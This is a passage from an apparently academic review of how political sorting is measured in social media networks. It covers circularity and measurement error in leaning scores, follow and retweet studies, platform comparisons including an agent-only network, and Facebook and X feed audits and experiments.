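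A better defence against the charge of circularity is that the model only uses follows of political accounts. When one ordinary user retweets another, neither user's score was calculated from a tie between them, so the scores could easily have put them on opposite sides. The finding could therefore have been false, so it isn't strictly circular. The scores also match outside records of votes and donations, which suggests that they measure more than following habits.

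Some circularity remains because the same causes can influence whom people follow and whom they retweet. Two neighbours may follow the same local politicians and retweet each other because they live in the same town. Their scores would then be similar for a reason unrelated to ideology, and their retweets would count as evidence of political sorting. Looking only at people who don't follow Obama doesn't remove this problem, since they may follow many other Democrats for the same reasons they retweet him.

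By contrast, a study that used the scores to ask whether people follow like-minded politicians would be circular in the strict sense.

### Ways to break the circle

A researcher can hold out some ties, estimate the scores from the rest, and measure gaps only across the held-out ties. In the random network described above, this would bring the assortativity back to about zero, because Ben's leaning would no longer enter Ann's score. The method works less well where people share contacts. In the six-account network, holding out the tie between A and B still leaves C pulling both of their scores in the same direction. Removing whole groups of connected accounts reduces this problem but leaves less data for estimating the scores.

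*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) covers methods that use a small labelled sample to correct predictions for a much larger one. In a test with house prices, reusing the prediction model's training data produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. Using the same network ties to estimate leanings and to measure sorting could similarly overstate the certainty of the results.

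If a study scores users only from their follows of reference accounts, such as politicians, and measures only ties between ordinary users, no tie influences its own leaning difference. This is easier than holding out ties and needs no extra data. It still leaves errors that people share because they live in the same place or have the same occupation. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues found that living nearby was the strongest predictor of a follow, so such errors could be large.

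**Using an independent signal.** Party registration and survey answers don't depend on who follows whom, so they avoid the circle altogether, but they cover fewer accounts. A researcher can also combine two imperfect signals, such as follows and news links, if their errors are independent of each other:

assortativity = (covariance between one account's follow score and its contact's news score) / (covariance between the same account's two scores)

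Random errors and differences in the units of the two scores cancel out of both covariances, so no estimate of the reliability is needed. The method's weakness is that it assumes the errors in the two scores are independent. If age affects both what people follow and which news they share, the errors are correlated and the estimate is biased again.

*Estimating Social Network Models with Link Misclassification* (2025) applies similar logic to errors in the recorded ties. It uses two noisy records of the same network and a characteristic that makes real ties more or less likely. These give six equations with six unknowns, including the rates at which each record misses real ties and adds false ones. The equations have a unique solution if the errors in the two records are independent.

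**Carrying uncertainty through the analysis.** Barberá's sampler produces many plausible positions for each user. A researcher can draw one position per user, calculate the leaning differences, and repeat this many times to get a range of results. Studies that use only each user's average position ignore this uncertainty, which is much greater for a user who follows three politicians than for one who follows fifty.

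The draws have to come from the fitted model, because adding new noise to an already noisy score counts the error twice and raises the mean squared difference by 4e² instead of 2e². The range can also be too narrow. Barberá's second stage keeps the politicians' positions fixed, so the draws leave out errors in those positions. Those errors would shift many connected users together.

Berry and colleagues recommend taking a random sample of ties, finding the true group of the account at each end, and training a model to predict whether both accounts belong to the group being studied. The model has to include one divided by the account's number of ties as an input. In their simulations, this gave unbiased estimates of homophily even though no model predicted individual accounts perfectly.

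Labelling the accounts at both ends of a tie can be expensive. The ego–alter model instead uses labels for single accounts, but predicts each account's group separately for every contact, using features of both. It still underestimated homophily by about 2.5%, but its estimates were sometimes closer to the truth than those of the tie-based model, which varied more from sample to sample. When neither method is practical, researchers can at least use labelled data held out of training to check whether errors are correlated across ties.

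None of these methods can show why connected accounts are similar. *Identification and Estimation of Network Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) used a new method that allows for unrecorded traits to estimate the effect of shared gender on Facebook friendships. Two standard methods gave much higher estimates. They also overestimated the effect in simulated networks of 550 people where the true value was known, while the new method recovered it. Estimates of political homophily may be too high for the same reason if people with similar politics also share hobbies or religious beliefs.

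### Scales from different countries and years

Many methods rescale scores to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose leanings have a standard deviation of 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, and assortativity is 0.6 in both. On a common scale, the mean squared differences between connected people are 0.51 and 0.13. Standardising each country's scores makes both 0.80, which removes the fourfold difference. Assortativity stays at 0.6 because rescaling doesn't affect a correlation. Researchers can therefore use standardised scores to compare how sorted ties are, but not how far apart connected people are.

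Even comparisons of sorting require equally reliable scores. Suppose users' leanings and the ties between them stay the same for five years, but users follow more politicians, and the reliability of their scores rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the true assortativity is 0.6, the estimate rises from 0.36 to 0.48, and the mean squared difference between the standardised scores falls from 1.28 to 1.04. Both changes look like growing segregation, although only the measurement has improved.

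Linking the scales requires something that stays the same across them. Barberá suggests using the European Parliament, where parties from different countries sit in shared political groups. Placing the members of each group at similar positions would align the national scales. This assumes that parties in the same group have similar views, which may not be true of parties that joined for tactical reasons. For comparisons over time, a researcher could fix the positions of politicians whose voting records have barely changed, then check whether the results depend on which politicians are chosen.

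### Scores that are missing for political reasons

Missing scores would distort the measured differences little if they were random, but moderates often leave less evidence of their politics. In Barberá's American sample, almost 40% of users were within 0.5 of the centre, but they sent only 21% of the tweets about Obama or Romney.

Suppose a method assigns leaning scores to 40% of partisans and 10% of moderates. If one person's chance of being scored is independent of the other's, both people have scores in 16% of ties between partisans, 4% of ties between a partisan and a moderate, and 1% of ties between moderates. Suppose also that each kind of tie makes up a third of the total, with cross-cutting shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, respectively. The cross-cutting share is then 30% among all ties, but about 16% among ties where both people have scores.

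If one side is harder to score, the two sides can also look different when they aren't. In the network where 45% of ties are within the left, 45% are within the right and 10% are cross-cutting, the true share of ties that cross to the other side is 10% for both sides. If a method scores 40% of left-leaning accounts and 20% of right-leaning ones, the share is 5% of the left's measured ties and 18% of the right's. The right looks more open because measuring a tie within the right requires scoring two right-leaning accounts, while measuring a cross-cutting tie requires scoring only one.

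Weighting can correct this if the researcher knows each tie's chance of being sampled. *Dirichlet Meets Horvitz and Thompson* (2025) estimates homophily from part of a network by giving more weight to ties that were less likely to be sampled. Its estimates converged on the true values as the sample grew. But the method assumes that every sampled account is labeled correctly, and the researcher knows the sampling probabilities because they designed the sample.

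When some accounts' leanings are missing, an account's chance of being included depends on its leaning, which is unknown for the accounts left out. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* found that every method it tested, including an analysis that used only labelled data, gave biased results when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself. A researcher would need an outside record, such as a voter file, to find out how often the estimation method scores people on each political side.

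## What studies of follow and retweet networks found about polarisation

Studies of political networks on social media reach quite different conclusions about how divided users are. Some cover different topics, platforms or years. Others differ mainly in what they count as a tie, how they estimate users' leanings or how they summarise the result.

### Retweets and mentions

Conover and colleagues showed that how polarised a network looks depends heavily on the kind of tie. Alongside the 2010 retweet network described earlier, they built a network of mentions, most of which were replies. They compared ties among users they had labelled by hand with a random baseline, in which each tie kept its starting point but led to a random user.

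Retweets between left and right occurred at 3–5% of the baseline rate, while mentions between them occurred at 68–77% of it. Together with the figures for ties within each side, these rates imply that about 2% of retweets crossed the divide, compared with about 28% of mentions by left-leaning users and 45% by right-leaning users. Both networks cover the same weeks and use the same labels, so the way users were scored can't explain the difference.

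Conover and colleagues suggest that people see opponents' posts under shared hashtags and reply to them rather than retweet them. For example, right-leaning users wrote nearly 30% of the tweets with the progressive hashtag #p2. Users who mixed left-wing and right-wing hashtags also sent and received more mentions across the divide. Much of the content disparaged the other side, so a mention network that mixes left and right can still be hostile.

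In their 2012 paper, Conover and colleagues report that the average left-leaning user followed 81 other left-leaning users in the sample, while the average right-leaning user followed 234 other right-leaning users. If two such users follow the same number of people on the other side, those people make up a smaller share of the accounts the right-leaning user follows.

### Election retweets from 2012 to 2019

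Barberá also found few retweets across the political divide in 15 million tweets that mentioned Obama or Romney during the 2012 presidential campaign, this time using scores estimated from follows. The earlier figure of 85% of retweets joining users with similar positions covers both candidates. Splitting users at a score of 0 instead puts both users on the same side in 89% of retweets about Obama and 80% of those about Romney.

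These two shares aren't directly comparable, because conservatives dominated the conversation about Obama. If the cross-side retweets went equally in both directions, random retweeting would produce about 62% same-side retweets for Obama and 52% for Romney.

Liberals retweeted more widely than conservatives. Users to the left of −0.5 took 18% of their retweets from users to the right of that point, while users at +0.5 or above took only 7% from users to the left of +0.5. Both figures count moderates as outsiders, so they don't show how often people retweeted their opponents. Part of the gap may also be because liberals who wanted to retweet something about Obama had many more posts from the other side to choose from.

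Wojcieszak and colleagues later found a similar asymmetry in sharing but not in following. They studied how Twitter users followed American politicians, commentators and news organisations, and shared their posts, between 2016 and 2019. They excluded moderates, who have no clear opposing side. For both liberals and conservatives, about 90% of the accounts they followed were on their own side, though this figure is partly circular because the leaning scores also came from follows. Liberals shared about 10 posts from their own side for every one from the other, while conservatives shared about 20.

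Even these ratios overstate how often people endorse the other side. Users added a comment to about a third of the opposing posts they shared, but to less than a tenth of the posts from their own side, and an automated classifier rated 63% of the comments on opposing posts as negative. Only about 5% of all shares were of opposing posts without a negative comment. A study that counts quote tweets as ordinary retweets will therefore overestimate cross-party endorsement.

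Quintana-Mathé and colleagues found in 2026, however, that party had relatively little influence on follows between ordinary users. People may therefore choose which politicians and commentators to follow by party, but choose most of their other contacts for other reasons.

### Political and other topics

In *Tweeting From Left to Right* (2015), Barberá and colleagues compared discussions of 12 topics using nearly 150 million tweets. Users mostly exchanged information with people of similar ideology when the topic was political, such as the 2012 election or the 2013 government shutdown. This pattern was much weaker in discussions of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and the 2014 Super Bowl.

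Sorting can also change over time within a single topic. Discussion of the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, began as a national conversation and later split along political lines. A researcher who collected only the first days of tweets would have reached a different conclusion from one who used the same method but started later.

Barberá and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have overestimated ideological segregation on social media. Studies that collect tweets by political hashtag or candidate name select the conversations in which segregation is strongest, so their results can be correct for those conversations without representing the platform as a whole.

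Later work on Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter, also found that polarisation differed greatly between topics. In *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) classified only about 13% of the posts in their English-language data as political. Among the political topics, international conflicts divided users much more sharply than the Los Angeles wildfires or diversity programmes did.

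### Media diets and bubbles

In *How Many People Live in Political Bubbles on Social Media?*, Eady, Nagler and colleagues (2019) surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans in 2016. They divided respondents into five groups by self-reported ideology, rather than inferring their politics from their networks, and looked at which accounts each group followed on Twitter. They found no evidence of strict echo chambers in which the two sides use entirely separate news sources.

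A summary by the research group behind the study, CSMaP's *How Many People Live in Echo Chambers on Social Media?* (2020), gives two sets of results that seem hard to reconcile:

- **Overlap:** for a randomly chosen liberal and conservative, just over half of the media accounts they follow come from the same part of the ideological range.
- **Bubbles:** 84% of the most liberal group and 78% of the most conservative group live in a bubble. Liberals count as being in one if less than 5% of the media accounts they follow are at least as far right as Fox News. Conservatives count if less than 5% are at least as far left as the cable channel MSNBC.

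Two people can share many news sources and still both live in a bubble by this definition. Suppose a liberal follows ten news accounts, all between MSNBC and Fox News, and a conservative follows six of the same accounts and four to the right of Fox News. Their media diets overlap by 60%, but both live in a bubble because neither follows anything from the far end of the other side.

The most liberal and most conservative groups overlapped much less in the politicians they followed than in the media accounts they followed. More than half of the respondents followed no politicians, and more than a third followed no media accounts. Many respondents who followed one-sided media on Twitter also said they watched television news from a variety of sources, so Twitter data alone can make someone's news sources look less varied than they are.

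Green and colleagues found in 2025 that the two sides often share different stories from the same outlet, so measuring overlap by outlet can also overstate how much they have in common.

### Comparing platforms

*The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2021) compared four platforms by plotting each user's leaning against the average leaning of their contacts. It defined leanings and ties differently across platforms.

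| Platform and topic | Source of leaning | What counts as a tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, abortion | News links in the user's posts | One user follows the other | Two camps, each tied mostly to itself |
| Facebook, vaccines | Likes on posts by pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine pages | Both users commented on the same post | Two camps, each tied mostly to itself |
| Reddit, politics | News links in the user's posts and comments | One user replied to the other | One left-leaning group |
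| Gab, all topics | News links in the user's posts | Both users commented on the same post | One right-leaning group |

To check whether topic explained the difference, Cinelli and colleagues compared Facebook and Reddit on news alone, using the same ratings of news outlets for both. Facebook users still formed separate camps and Reddit users did not.

This comparison uses the same topic and ratings for both platforms, but different kinds of ties. On Facebook, people like and comment on posts by the same pages. If they mostly comment on pages they like, users who comment on the same post will almost automatically have similar leanings. A Reddit tie is a reply, and Conover and colleagues' results suggest that replies connect people with different political leanings far more often than endorsements do. Facebook may well be more segregated than Reddit, but some of the measured difference could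 come from the choice of ties.

Cinelli and colleagues point out that Reddit and Gab could each be a single echo chamber. When nearly everyone on a network leans the same way, leanings vary too little for a user's leaning to be strongly related to that of their contacts. The results for these two networks therefore don't show that their users meet a wide range of views.

*Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024) uses the term "echo platform" for a platform where most users are like-minded and see few opposing opinions. It finds that Reddit's users are about as uniform as those of "alt-tech" platforms, which are alternatives to the mainstream ones, but that they lean left.

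### Bluesky and the sorting of users between platforms

Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, estimated the political leanings of Bluesky users in the weeks around the platform's opening to the public in February 2024. They averaged the ratings of the news sites each user linked to. Most users leaned left, as earlier research had found for Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. However, the researchers could rate only 13.6% of the posts with links, and they scored only users who had shared at least five rated links.

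Salloum and colleagues studied reposts, Bluesky's equivalent of retweets, from December 2024 to May 2025. They used a language model to label each user as for, against or neutral on a topic, based on up to ten posts the user had written or reposted about it. The table shows four of their ten topics. The remaining users on each topic were neutral.

| Topic | Larger side | Smaller side | Adaptive E–I index | Assortativity |
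|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | 82% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Russia–Ukraine | 71% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 75% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| TikTok ban | 24% | 8% | 0.62 | 0.54 |

In the Trump network, the adaptive E–I index suggests strong separation, while assortativity suggests almost none. Suppose that in a hypothetical network 99% of accounts oppose Trump and 1% support him, and a pair on opposite sides is 15% as likely to be connected as a pair on the same side. The adaptive E–I index compares those two rates of connection, so it is 0.74. But 94% of a typical supporter's ties are still to opponents, because there are so many of them. Knowing which side an account is on therefore barely helps predict which side its contacts are on, and assortativity is only about 0.06. Only 0.3% of all ties are cross-cutting, which might suggest that the two sides have no contact.

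Labelling errors matter a lot when one side is this small. If the language model mislabelled just 1% of Trump's opponents as supporters, those users would be 0.8% of all users and most of the apparent supporters. Including them would make the real supporters look less separate than they are. Supporters could also look more separate than they are, because a repost can determine both a user's label and their ties. Salloum and colleagues only spot-checked the labels and report that errors were most common with sarcasm and very short texts.

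Salloum and colleagues also divided users into groups based on their reposts alone. For discussion of AI, the two resulting groups had an adaptive E–I index of 0.94, compared with 0.59 for the sides based on stance. But most users in both groups were neutral, so the high score mostly reflects a separation between people who don't disagree. The groups could differ in their interests or in the accounts they found first.

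The minorities on Bluesky may be small partly because users sort themselves between platforms. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) compares users' leanings during the 2020 and 2024 American election cycles. In 2024, Bluesky's users leaned strongly left, and those of Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, were mostly on the far right. Political engagement on Bluesky in 2024 looked nearly identical to that on Twitter in 2020. This is consistent with left-leaning users having moved from Twitter to Bluesky, but the comparison is qualitative and does not track individual users.

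If people sort themselves in this way, studies of single platforms can miss growing segregation. Suppose one platform has equally many users on the left and right, and 20% of its ties are cross-cutting, which gives an assortativity of 0.6. The users then split into two equal platforms, one 95% left and the other 95% right, and ties form at random within each. Assortativity falls to 0 on each platform, but rises to 0.81 across the two combined, because only 9.5% of all ties are now cross-cutting.

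### A network of language-model agents

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) measured political homophily on Chirper.ai, a social network where every user is a language-model agent that can post, reply and follow others. The posts date from April 2023 to May 2024, so the results may not hold for newer models.

GPT-4o Mini labelled each political post three times, instructed to take a liberal perspective once, a conservative one once and a moderate one once, and each post received the majority label. An agent's leaning was the average of its posts' labels, with liberal posts counted as +1 and conservative posts as −1, the reverse of this report's scale. The analysis included only agents with at least five political posts and an average at least 0.25 from the centre, which left 1,678 liberals and 310 conservatives.

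The study compared the agents' follows with published figures for people, and the results point in different directions.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-side ties, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Same-side ties, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| How one-sided each user's follows are | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The agents look more divided than people in the first and third rows and less divided in the other two. The study concludes that the agents cluster less by group than people do but are more polarised. Much of this pattern could come from the unequal sizes of the two groups.

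The third measure compares each agent's follows with an even split between liberals and conservatives. But 84% of the agents are liberal, so an agent that follows others at random will mostly follow liberals. If the measure runs from 0 to 1, random follows would give about 0.69, not far below the actual 0.78. Group sizes also limit the second measure. About 74% of random ties would join agents on the same side, so even if every agent followed only its own side, the ratio could not exceed about 1.36, which is below the human figure of 1.40.

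The first and last rows can also be reconciled. Given the group sizes, 26% of ties would be cross-cutting if agents were paired at random, and the ratio of 0.34 means that about 9% were. An assortativity of 0.13 fits this figure if conservatives, who are 16% of the agents, account for about 5% of the ends of ties. Randomly rewiring the network while keeping each agent's number of ties would then make about 10% of ties cross-cutting, close to the actual share. On this reading, there are few cross-cutting ties mainly because conservative agents have few ties of any kind.

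The agents tended to follow others who posted about similar things, and connected agents became more alike over time. Each leaning is an average over all of an agent's political posts, so any political homophily could reflect influence after the follow as well as the initial choice of whom to follow. The human figures come from separate studies that did not use these labels, so the table can't show whether agents sort themselves more or less than people do.

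### Real disagreements and differences in measurement

The findings of two studies conflict only if they would still differ after using the same scores, ties and summary. By this test, the contrast between retweets and mentions is a real difference in behaviour, because Conover and colleagues changed the kind of tie but kept the same labels. The contrast between the 2012 election and the Super Bowl is also a real difference. The two descriptions of media diets on Twitter don't conflict, because they summarise the same follows in different ways.

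The evidence is less clear on whether liberals or conservatives are more insular. Conservatives were more one-sided in what they retweeted, both in 2012 and 2016–2019. But in the survey by Eady and colleagues, liberals were slightly more likely to be in a media bubble, and Wojcieszak and colleagues found almost no difference in whom the two sides followed.

The last result changes when we account for how many liberal and conservative accounts were available to follow. Without the moderates, Wojcieszak and colleagues' list had 1,213 liberal accounts and 506 conservative ones, so someone choosing from it at random would follow about 71% liberals and 29% conservatives. Liberals chose their own side 89.5% of the time, about 19 percentage points above that baseline, while conservatives chose theirs 88.5% of the time, about 59 points above it. The baseline is rough because it ignores how popular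 each account is, but the comparison suggests that conservatives were considerably more selective, which agrees with the results for retweets.

The split Hartmann and colleagues found between network studies and studies of people's whole media diets may not be a real disagreement either. A person can retweet only allies while arguing with opponents in replies and watching the same television news as everyone else. Follow and retweet data don't show how much that person sees from each side, because they don't record which posts appeared in anyone's feed.

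## What platform logs and experiments show about actual exposure

A post can pass through four stages: a contact posts it, the platform shows it to a user, the user clicks on it, and the user reshares it. The mix of left-leaning and right-leaning posts can change at each stage.

Suppose Rosa, who is on the left, follows nine left-wing accounts that each post once a day and one right-wing commentator who posts 30 times a day. Of her ties, 10% are cross-cutting, but 77% of her contacts' posts come from the right. If the platform shows her 20 of those posts, including eight by the commentator, 40% of the posts in her feed come from the right. If she clicks on five, including one by the commentator, the share among her clicks is 20%, and if she reshares only posts from the left, the share among her reshares is zero. Estimating her exposure from a follow network would therefore give 10%, and estimating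 it from a retweet network would give 0%, both well below the 40% in her feed.

Feeds also contain posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that only 20% of posts in X's default feed came from followed accounts. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) reports about 63% for a sample of French Twitter users two years earlier. The samples are too different to show a trend, but in both, a follow network misses a substantial part of the feed.

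### Cross-cutting news on Facebook

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, tracked news links through the first three stages. They studied 10.1 million American users who had stated an ideology in their profile, and 226,000 links to political and other serious news that at least 20 such users had shared between July 2014 and January 2015. Each link's score was the average stated ideology of the people who shared it. Friends' posts gave the users about 3.8 billion chances to see these links. The links appeared on the users' screens 903 million times, and the users clicked on them 59 million times.

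| Links | Cross-cutting share for liberals | Cross-cutting share for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

The first two rows are published figures. The last two are calculated from the paper's estimates of relative rates, assuming that neutral links behave the same way as like-minded ones. The feed was less likely to show a cross-cutting link than a like-minded one, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. Once a link was on screen, users were also less likely to click it if it was cross-cutting, by 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives. Facebook's summary, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), reports that 24.9% of the news clicked by all users combined was cross-cutting. A blurb that *Science* printed with the paper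 gives reductions of 15% from ranking and 70% from clicking, which don't match the paper's estimates.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limited exposure more than the algorithm did, which is true of conservatives but not of liberals. For liberals, ranking had a slightly larger effect than their choices about what to click, and both effects were small compared with the effect of who their friends were and what those friends shared.

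All these figures describe people who state their ideology on Facebook, a limitation that Bakshy and colleagues acknowledge. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, call them a small minority of users. The 10.1 million users Bakshy and colleagues studied are equal to about 4% of the 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the United States in late 2020. People who put a political label in their profile probably have more like-minded friends than other users and click more selectively. If so, these figures overstate how one-sided a typical user's exposure was. The bias in the ranking estimate is harder to predict, because the ranking depends partly on each user's past clicks.

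### Whole sites and single links

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) covered 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Presumably few of them had stated an ideology, so a study this large has to rely on predicted leanings. For each political news item, the researchers compared the people who could have seen it, those who saw it and those who engaged with it.

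Their segregation index is the average conservative share of the audience for the news that conservatives see, minus the same average for the news that liberals see. It is 0 if both sides see the same news and 1 if they see none of the same news. They report that segregation is high, and that it rises from the potential audience to the actual one and again among people who engage.

The first of these increases is disputed. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (Messing, 2023) points out that ranking raised overall segregation only when the analysis scored whole domains. When each link was scored separately, segregation was much higher but did not differ meaningfully before and after ranking. Messing had worked at Facebook and co-authored the 2015 study.

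An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of all views go to two news sites, one with an audience that is 80% conservative and the other with an audience that is 20% conservative. The other half go to a video platform with two videos, whose audiences are split in the same way. The index is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 when scored by link. When scored by domain, it is only 0.18, because the video platform counts as evenly mixed. If the ranking drops every link to the video platform, the domain index doubles to 0.36 while the link index stays at 0.36. In a longer critique, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing suggests that Facebook's ranking may have favoured other links over those to mixed sites such as YouTube.

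In a reply printed with the letter, González-Bailón and Lazer answer that the link-level data do show effects of ranking. Ranking increased segregation in news shared by users and pages, and greatly reduced it in news shared in groups. Segregation also rose among the users most interested in politics. They add that audience scores became more polarised after ranking in both the link-level and domain-level analyses, mainly because a uniformly conservative cluster grew. An overall effect near zero can therefore be the sum of opposite effects, and it could change if people spent more time in groups.

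### Reducing posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues, working in the same collaboration between Meta and academics, estimated leanings with an internal Facebook classifier that gave each user a value from 0 (left) to 1 (right). They treated users above 0.5 as conservative and everyone else as liberal. They gave each page or group the average value of its audience. They counted friends, pages and groups as liberal at 0.4 or below and as conservative at 0.6 or above, which would be −0.2 and +0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1.

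By this measure, the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Posts about politics made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

In the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. The final sample had 23,377 people.

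| Source of the posts viewed | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Less than half of the share that like-minded posts lost in participants' feeds went to cross-cutting posts. Participants also engaged with a larger fraction of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller fraction of the cross-cutting posts. A network built from their reshares would therefore have understated how much their feeds had changed.

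Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation (hostility to the other side). They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

Errors in the classifier would loosen that limit somewhat. If it labels a conservative as liberal, the experiment hides liberal posts from them instead of conservative ones. Suppose 10% of participants were misclassified this way and the experiment had the opposite effect on their attitudes. The measured average would be 80% of the true effect, so the limit for correctly classified people would be 0.15 instead of 0.12, which is still small. The results also held when Nyhan and colleagues left out users with classifier scores between 0.4 and 0.6, where errors are most likely.

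The experiment can't rule out effects that build up over years, or effects of increasing like-minded content, which the researchers avoided for ethical reasons. Facebook is also only one source of political information, and opinions may be unusually hard to shift during a presidential election.

### Audits of Twitter and X

Twitter never gave outside researchers access to its users' algorithmic feeds, so auditors have had to collect feeds themselves. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, set up 20 test accounts before the 2022 midterm elections. Each account first followed one Senate candidate, then followed accounts that its contacts retweeted or that Twitter recommended. The test accounts never posted or liked anything. Twice a day for most of November, a script saved the first 50 posts from the algorithmic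 feed and the first 50 from the chronological feed, which contains only posts from an account's network, newest first. Twitter restricted two of the accounts, which left 18 accounts and 90,544 posts.

Duskin and colleagues scored authors at −1, 0 or +1 according to which political influencers they retweeted. The networks of the left-leaning test accounts averaged −0.65 and those of the right-leaning ones +0.72, a gap of 1.37. The gap between authors in the two groups' feeds was larger, at 1.54. By comparison, the algorithm moved the average author score about 0.12 to the right. Authors who retweet no influencers also score 0, so a feed near the centre could be balanced or unpolitical.

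In the audit, about 21% of posts in the chronological feeds linked to outside sites, but under 4% of those in the algorithmic feeds did. A study that scored feeds only by their news links would therefore miss nearly all the posts in the algorithmic feeds.

*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes test accounts that also posted. Accounts that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the right in both what they saw and what they shared, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre. The study estimated leanings from links and hashtags, so the drift could partly reflect a change in which posts had a score.

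Bouchaud and colleagues studied 463 volunteers in France who installed a browser extension in early 2023. They scored accounts from −1 to +1 by their closeness, in a retweet network, to leading politicians of the far left, centre and far right. They then measured amplification. If a feed shows 10% of all posts by a user's contacts but 12% of those by left-wing contacts, the amplification of left-wing contacts is +20%.

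For participants on the left and centre-left, amplification was +21% for posts by like-minded contacts and −31% for posts by right-leaning contacts. For those on the centre-right, it was −24% for like-minded contacts and +88% for contacts further right, though there were only 33 such participants and the interval around the last figure runs from 31% to 168%. Even so, the algorithm doesn't seem to have simply shown everyone more posts from their own side. Participants also saw posts from accounts they didn't follow, which a diversity score based on follows would have missed. These posts varied more in leaning than those from followed accounts, and far-right posts were roughly two to four times as common among them.

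Several audits found that recommendations favoured the right, but the reason is less clear. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* used party membership to label the leanings of 436 politicians. X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party, while politicians from the governing SPD appeared about a twelfth as often as expected from how much they posted. The AfD's greater exposure may reflect more likes and retweets on its posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) studied real users' feeds from before Twitter became X, and found that right-leaning accounts' extra visibility fits better with their agitating posts, or with attention from Elon Musk, than with the algorithm favouring their politics. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) also reports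 a rightward skew.

### Field experiments on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether X's algorithm changes opinions. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, with a final sample of 4,965 people. A browser extension saved posts from both feeds for several hundred of them, and a language model, Llama 3, labelled posts and the accounts participants followed by political leaning.

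Conservative posts made up 34.2% of political posts in the algorithmic feeds and 31.3% in the chronological ones. Among Democrats, the algorithm raised the share from 5.4% to 9.3%, giving them slightly more exposure to the other side.

Among the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of views about policy and current events. Participants who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't make a corresponding move to the left. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or affective polarisation.

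The accounts people follow may explain the difference. Of the participants who turned the algorithm on, 11.7% followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would also have been 9 percentage points higher. People who later turn the algorithm off keep following the accounts they found through it. However, Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed just react differently.

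Part of the follow network results from the platform's earlier recommendations, which affects any study that treats follows as the user's choice and ranking as the platform's. Messing later acknowledged that the 2015 Facebook study left this out when it compared friends, ranking and clicks.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and software moved these up or down the feed, whatever the leaning of the source. According to Northeastern University, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler.

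The contrast with the Facebook experiment suggests that hostility in a feed may matter more for affective polarisation than the leaning of its sources, though the experiments also differ in platform, year and length of treatment. Milli and colleagues (2025) report a consistent result in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They asked users how they felt after each post, and posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm left users with a worse view of the other side than posts from a chronological feed did. However, feelings measured straight after a post may fade.

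### Logs, audits and experiments compared

Platform logs cover millions of people at every stage, which no outside method can match. But they can't cleanly separate the user's choices from the algorithm's, because the algorithm learns from earlier clicks. Test accounts avoid this problem by never clicking. They show what the algorithm does with a given follow network, which may be quite different from what it does for someone who has used the platform for ten years. Browser extensions record real feeds, but only on desktop computers and only for volunteers.

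Randomised experiments are the best evidence about causes, but they estimate the effect of one change on a small group while everyone else's feed stays the same. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, politicians and commentators might start to write differently. Milli and colleagues note that experiments of this kind can't capture that.

### Whether ties predicted exposure

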